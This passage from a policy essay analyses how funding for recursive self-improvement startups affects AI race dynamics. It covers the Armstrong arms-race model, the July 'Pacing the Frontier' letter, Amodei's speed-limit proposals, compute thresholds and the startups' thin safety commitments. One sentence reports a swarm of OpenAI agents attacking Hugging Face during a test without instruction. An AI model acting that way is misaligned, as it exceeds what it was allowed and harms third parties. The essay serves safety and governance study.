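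Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number $\mu$ sets how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If $\mu$ is 8, dropping every precaution makes up only an eighth of the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams, so it rarely changes the winner. If $\mu$ is 1, a reckless weak team can often beat a careful strong one.

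Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same safety level, and each has a $1/n$ chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than letting a rival win. The cost is an extra disaster risk of $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

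$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

The model caps $s$ at 1. Adding teams lowers $s$ because each team is then less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap $\Delta$ between the two strongest teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to $s - \Delta$, which makes winning worth $s - \Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1 - e)$. The leader can therefore set its safety no higher than $\Delta/e$, because above that level the runner-up would gain by overtaking it.

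In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take more risks than strong ones. The table applies the formulas for all three cases to a race that grows from three teams to seven, as if the four core startups joined three large laboratories as equals. Enmity is 0.5 throughout, and the numbers are illustrative.

| What teams know | Importance of capability ($\mu$) | Disaster risk, 3 teams | Disaster risk, 7 teams |
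|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 33% | 71% |
| Their own capability | 1 | 63% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 53% | 75% |
| Nothing | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 8 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Everyone's capability | 8 | 9% | 19% |

More teams usually mean more risk. The one exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only the weak teams take risks, and with seven teams it is less likely that a weak team wins.

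Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model. Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk compared with complete ignorance, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. AI developers today publish benchmark scores and watch each other's releases, so they are much closer to the case where everyone knows everyone's capability.

### Where the assumptions fit badly

The model gives every new team the same chance of being strong, but a startup with less computing power than Google, OpenAI or Anthropic has a lower chance. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, the runner-up's is 0.6 and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety level is the gap of 0.3 divided by enmity, or 0.6. A startup with a capability of 0.2 does not change this, because it ranks below the runner-up. A startup at 0.8 cuts the gap to 0.1 and the leader's safety level to 0.2, which raises the disaster risk from 40 to 80 percent.

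The number of startups therefore matters less than whether any of them gets close to the leader. The leader might still react before that happens if it expected a startup to catch up, and the promise of recursive self-improvement is that a small company could catch up quickly.

Safety is also purely a disadvantage in the model. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, objected that an AI may need some safety to be effective in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator to the equations. The objection is reasonable for ordinary failures, since customers avoid products that delete their files, but weaker for rare disasters, which may not show up until after a company has won its customers.

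The concept of enmity is hard to apply to companies that own parts of each other. Alphabet has a stake in four of the six startups, so it would profit if one of them beat Google. That should make Alphabet less willing to take risks to keep them from winning. But the startups' founders make their own safety decisions, and they may care a great deal about being first.

The model also ends with the first AI, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few months and can respond to each other's accidents. It also leaves out any harm from one company holding all the power. A race with a single team would be perfectly safe in the model, although many people would find that outcome alarming for other reasons.

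### More competitors

Investors are funding startups to build self-improving AI, which some leaders of the large laboratories warn about. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that self-improving AI calls for "extreme caution" and that he expected voluntary slowdowns. *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, mentions his warning alongside the $650 million for Recursive and the $50 million for Inherent, a smaller startup that former DeepMind researchers founded to develop self-improving AI.

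There is little evidence that these companies have narrowed the gap with the leading developers. Recursive's records came from small training tasks and GPU kernels, and Ricursive's best published result is a score among downloadable American models. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that the rest will struggle to catch up. If companies as large as Google and Meta will struggle, a startup with 43 employees will struggle even more.

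The number of teams can also fall again. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, and when a large laboratory hires a failed startup's staff, the effect is roughly the same. The investment's lasting result may then be a few years of extra research that one of the original competitors absorbs.

### Departures of senior researchers

Researchers who leave a large laboratory may slow its work and take know-how to a competitor. Both effects would narrow the gap between the leader and other developers. Mirendil is the clearest case, because its founders worked on automated research at Anthropic and now plan to sell similar tools to other organisations.

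Anthropic does not seem to have slowed much. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mirendil's founders had left ten months earlier. Sceptics point out that Anthropic removed much of the data from METR's public report and that its spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' abilities. The estimate is therefore an uncertain measure of how much AI helped, but it suggests that the departures did not badly hurt the laboratory.

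Google's record since Jeff Dean and his three colleagues left is less informative. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that the laboratory's chief credits self-improvement with quicker releases, but by his own account much of the work behind the recent gains dates from before the four left. Any damage from their departure might not appear until 2027.

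Competition for researchers can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A safety-minded startup could put the same pressure on Google. However, Dean describes Discovery Loop's ideal recruits as collaborative, versatile and committed to its mission, and does not mention safety.

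### Published methods that others adopt

A published method gives the most help to companies that did not already have it. In the earlier example, suppose a startup publishes a technique that the leader had already discovered, and it raises the runner-up's capability from 0.6 to 0.8. The gap shrinks to 0.1, as it would if a strong new competitor had joined. If the technique were new to both and helped them equally, the gap would stay the same, and the race would speed up but, in the model, would not become more dangerous.

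Developers of much larger models adopted Muon from the NanoGPT speedrun, and they could adopt Recursive's released kernels and training changes in the same way. No large laboratory appears to have said it has done so.

Even if some have adopted the code, the effect is probably modest, because Recursive's margins over earlier results were mostly small. Publication also let outsiders check for reward hacking, a safety benefit that the race model omits. Ricursive's Ripple is different because the company released the model itself. A developer can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, even if users find a serious fault in it.

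### Pressure on the large laboratories to match

A startup might speed up the race without catching the leaders if its announcements persuaded them to move resources into self-improvement. This would be the most worrying way for a startup to affect the race, because the large laboratories could put far more computing power into the work than the startup could.

The large laboratories were working on self-improvement before most of these startups existed. Google's AlphaEvolve improved a component of Gemini in 2025, and Harsh Mehta started Anthropic's automated research platform before he left to co-found Mirendil. The startups seem to be more a product of the race than its cause, because their founders learned that automated research was promising while working on it for the large laboratories.

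OpenAI and Anthropic also watch each other much more closely than they watch Recursive. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) attributes the acceleration to AI's growing ability, across the industry, to build the next generation of AI. It discusses Anthropic's largest competitors and China, but its plan addresses "each frontier AI company" without singling out the new firms. The two companies' focus could change within weeks if a startup published a series of passes with growing gains.

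### The case that the money does little harm

The startups' funding is small even compared with that of one younger competitor. Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in its Series E, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. That is almost six times what the four core startups have raised together. Without the startups' funding, the largest developers would have been racing at almost the same speed.

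The money might make the outcome safer by spreading power more widely. If only two or three companies can automate AI research, they could gain a lead over every other company, university and government. Mirendil wants to sell outsiders the tools to do this research themselves, and outsiders who understand the technology can more easily notice a large laboratory's mistakes.

Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* considers Anthropic's leaders sincere but points out that any market leader would like its competitors to stop trying to catch up. A startup could fairly ask why it should accept a slowdown that the companies ahead of it designed.

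The argument works better for access to tools than for superintelligence. Giving a hundred companies good research agents would spread power, but if each company could start an uncontrolled improvement loop, any of them could cause an accident. Mirendil's customers would have only research agents unless Lor became powerful enough to start such a loop. Recursive aims to build a superintelligence itself, so success would make it another company that holds power rather than spread power to others.

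### The July letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the option to slow down later, not for an immediate pause, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* explains.

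The letter's signatories acknowledged that no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This is the main point of the race model, in which each team may prefer a careful race but still gain by cutting its own safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording.

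Fortune (2026) names Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety Anca Dragan among the signatories. The number of signatures rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 in Willison's account, which also lists Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Staff of two other venture-backed laboratories, Thinking Machines and the small self-improvement startup Inherent, also signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

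None of these accounts names anyone from the six companies compared here. That is weak evidence that nobody from those companies signed, because the accounts name only the most famous signatories. Also, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A signature would not have committed a startup to anything, since employees signed for themselves and the request was to the government.

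In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy organisation, identify three claims behind the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and having the option to slow down is a good response. They think the claims are uncertain but serious enough to justify preparations that would have few downsides if the danger proved exaggerated. Any such preparations would have to include small companies, because a startup that succeeded would be doing the kind of research the letter describes.

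### Amodei's plan and who has joined it

Amodei's first essay, published on September 12, went further than the letter by calling for companies to slow down now. His reasons were that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test without being told to. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm that they have done so, while training continues.

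His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. But thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because each has intellectual property to protect. None of the six startups appears to have made a similar pledge.

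Evaluators would be a bigger burden for a startup than for Anthropic. Two evaluators at Discovery Loop would equal nearly 5 percent of its staff, and its secrets may be almost all it has. But a small company would be easier to inspect, because it runs fewer projects.

In the race model, teams can take more risks when they know more about each other, which is a further problem with evaluators. A competitor might hurry if it learned that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. The evaluators' information reduces risk only if it helps companies trust an agreement to slow down, which is how Amodei wants to use it. Armstrong and colleagues likewise thought that coordination could move teams away from a dangerous equilibrium.

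Competitors who agree to limit their output can break antitrust law, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses the problem for lawyers. Startups make the problem harder, because a pact that excluded them would leave them free to continue, and one that large companies wrote and imposed on them could look like a cartel.

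The White House accord of September 29 does not include the startups either. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026). They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Google and Nvidia hold minority stakes in several of the startups, but their signatures do not bind those companies.

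They could have more influence as suppliers. Google, for example, provides computing to three of the startups and could require a safety test before renting them enough chips for a very large training run. None of the announced agreements mentions such a condition, and a provider that imposed one alone might lose the customer.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. That requirement would fit recursive self-improvement startups well, because the dangerous part of their work could happen before they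 sell anything.

The speed limit is the proposal that would most directly affect improvement loops. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it used the time partly to fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

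If a laboratory trains a new frontier model every 120 days and does no research during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by 12 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 50 to 75 percent. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of true self-improvement from dangerous abilities. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then gain only 84 days.

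Even the longer wait might not affect the startups, because it applies to models that advance the frontier, and a startup could run its loop on an older model or a rented one. Anthropic's promise covers only Anthropic's research. If the company sold a new model within two weeks of training it, a customer could in principle use it for AI research before Anthropic did, unless Anthropic's classifiers blocked the requests.

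Amodei admits to a tension in his position, because a leading company can pull others towards better practices but "being ahead also accelerates the field". thezvi is harsher, arguing that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety work. The startups add to the acceleration but have so far done little to raise standards.

### Which laws would apply

The duties in American state laws on frontier AI mostly depend on a company's size. California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These large developers must publish a safety framework and report on catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two thresholds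 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also has a $500 million revenue threshold.

None of the six startups is known to have revenue near $500 million. Money from investors does not count as revenue, so Discovery Loop could raise another billion dollars and remain exempt. California combines the revenue of companies under common control, but a minority investor such as Alphabet does not control the startups it has a stake in.

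A revenue test makes sense for dangers that come from products used by millions of people, but it fits badly when a company plans to improve its AI in private before releasing it. If a startup's revenue passed $500 million in March 2028, California's heaviest duties would apply to it only from January 2029, and its system might have gone through dozens of rounds of self-improvement by then.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. But these duties generally begin when a developer puts a model on the European market, so they might not apply to a company that used its model only for its own research.

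Anthropic has proposed a federal rule with a wider financial test, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It would cover developers that train a model with more than $10^{25}$ operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Discovery Loop and Mirendil have each raised $1.2 billion, so each would meet the spending test only if it spent more than four fifths of that on AI research in one year. Anthropic also suggests that a threshold based on capabilities should replace the compute threshold over time, which would better suit companies that specialise in efficiency.

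Congress does not appear to have passed any of these ideas between October and early December 2026. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with some congressional offices leaked in the autumn. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model. On November 30, Amodei was still describing his principles as an early outline.

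Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Such a ban would affect Recursive and Ineffable even if they earned little, since both say they want to build a superintelligence. It would affect Mirendil or Noeri only if the systems they built turned out to be superintelligent.

### Does $10 million of computing reach the European threshold?

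Mirendil says the computing for its coding model cost less than $10 million. Whether a project that small can cross the EU's threshold depends on how many operations a dollar buys.

By Magic's figures, its larger run used $1.63 \times 10^{24}$ operations and cost about $4 million. At that rate, $10 million would buy about $4.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

A calculation from the hardware gives another. An Nvidia H100 can do roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second at the usual 16-bit precision. If it works at 40 percent of that speed and costs $2 an hour to rent, then

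$$\frac{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 3{,}600}{2} = 7.2 \times 10^{17} \text{ operations per dollar}$$

The chip's maximum speed doubles at 8-bit precision, but developers may find it harder to use fully, so the last row of the table is calculated at 35 percent utilization.

| Assumption | Operations for $10 million | Cost of $10^{25}$ | Cost of $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic's reported cost | $4.1 \times 10^{24}$ | $25 million | $245 million |
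| H100 at $2 an hour, 16-bit | $7.2 \times 10^{24}$ | $14 million | $139 million |
| H100 at $2 an hour, 8-bit | $12.6 \times 10^{24}$ | $8 million | $79 million |

A $10 million run would exceed the European threshold of $10^{25}$ operations only under the most favourable of the three assumptions. If only half of Mirendil's budget went on the final training run, the model would fall short under all three. Mirendil-Base was therefore probably below the threshold, though not far below. As chips get cheaper, a project with the same budget could exceed it within a few years.

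Ricursive's Ripple is closer to the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations because it had a budget of $32 million. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model that uses all of its 65 billion parameters would reach the threshold with about 26 trillion tokens, which is a large but plausible amount. The EU's market condition might also be easier to meet because anyone can download Ripple.

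The startups can certainly afford to exceed the compute thresholds with their next models. At Magic's price per operation, Recursive's $410 million agreement with Amazon would buy about $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ operations, enough to pass even California's threshold if the company spent most of them on one model. California would then require Recursive to publish some information about the model and report serious incidents, but the company's revenue would be too low for the heavier duties to apply.

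Compute thresholds also become less useful if these companies succeed. If a startup's improvement loop made training ten times as efficient, a model that would have needed $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations would need only $5 \times 10^{24}$, and would fall below the European threshold with the same abilities. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it would first have to know what the model could do.

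### What the startups have promised

No law or industry agreement clearly covers the startups, so their own commitments matter more. The table shows the closest thing to a safety commitment in each company's announced plans and results.

| Company | Closest thing to a safety commitment | Does it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | Checks its results for reward hacking and released its code | No |
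| Ricursive | None known | No |
| Mirendil | Researchers can follow and stop Lor's agents | No, this is a product feature |
| Discovery Loop | Public benefit corporation | Yes, but only to a broad purpose |
| Noeri | A person approves each change | Perhaps, through customers' contracts |
| Ineffable | None known | No |

Discovery Loop's status as a public benefit corporation is the only entry that is legally binding. In Delaware, where most venture-backed startups incorporate, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2 percent of the shares can sue the directors for failing to do so, which rules out a member of the public who fears an accident.

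Dean describes the benefit as bringing science and technology to the world "much faster". Directors who took that purpose seriously might feel obliged to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, so the legal form does not keep a company out of the race.

Recursive needs a safety policy more than the other startups do, because it makes the most literal claim to recursive self-improvement. Its checks for reward hacking make its results more reliable and its self-improvement loop safer. But a system could pass all of those checks and still be dangerous because it was very good at something harmful.

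Some of Recursive's staff have worked with stricter precautions. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes running the self-modifying agents in isolated environments under human supervision. These precautions were sensible for a university experiment, and Recursive may well use similar ones, but the paper does not commit the company to them. Schlak found the company's founders guarded about how they are proceeding.

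Recursive's co-founder thinks self-improving AI is as likely as not within five years, so the company should be able to say what it would do if its own system were the first to improve itself. It could, for example, promise to have outside evaluators test each agent before letting it change the code that trains its successor, and to stop the loop if the agent fails. Such a promise would be easiest to make now, before the company has customers waiting or a closed loop to stop.
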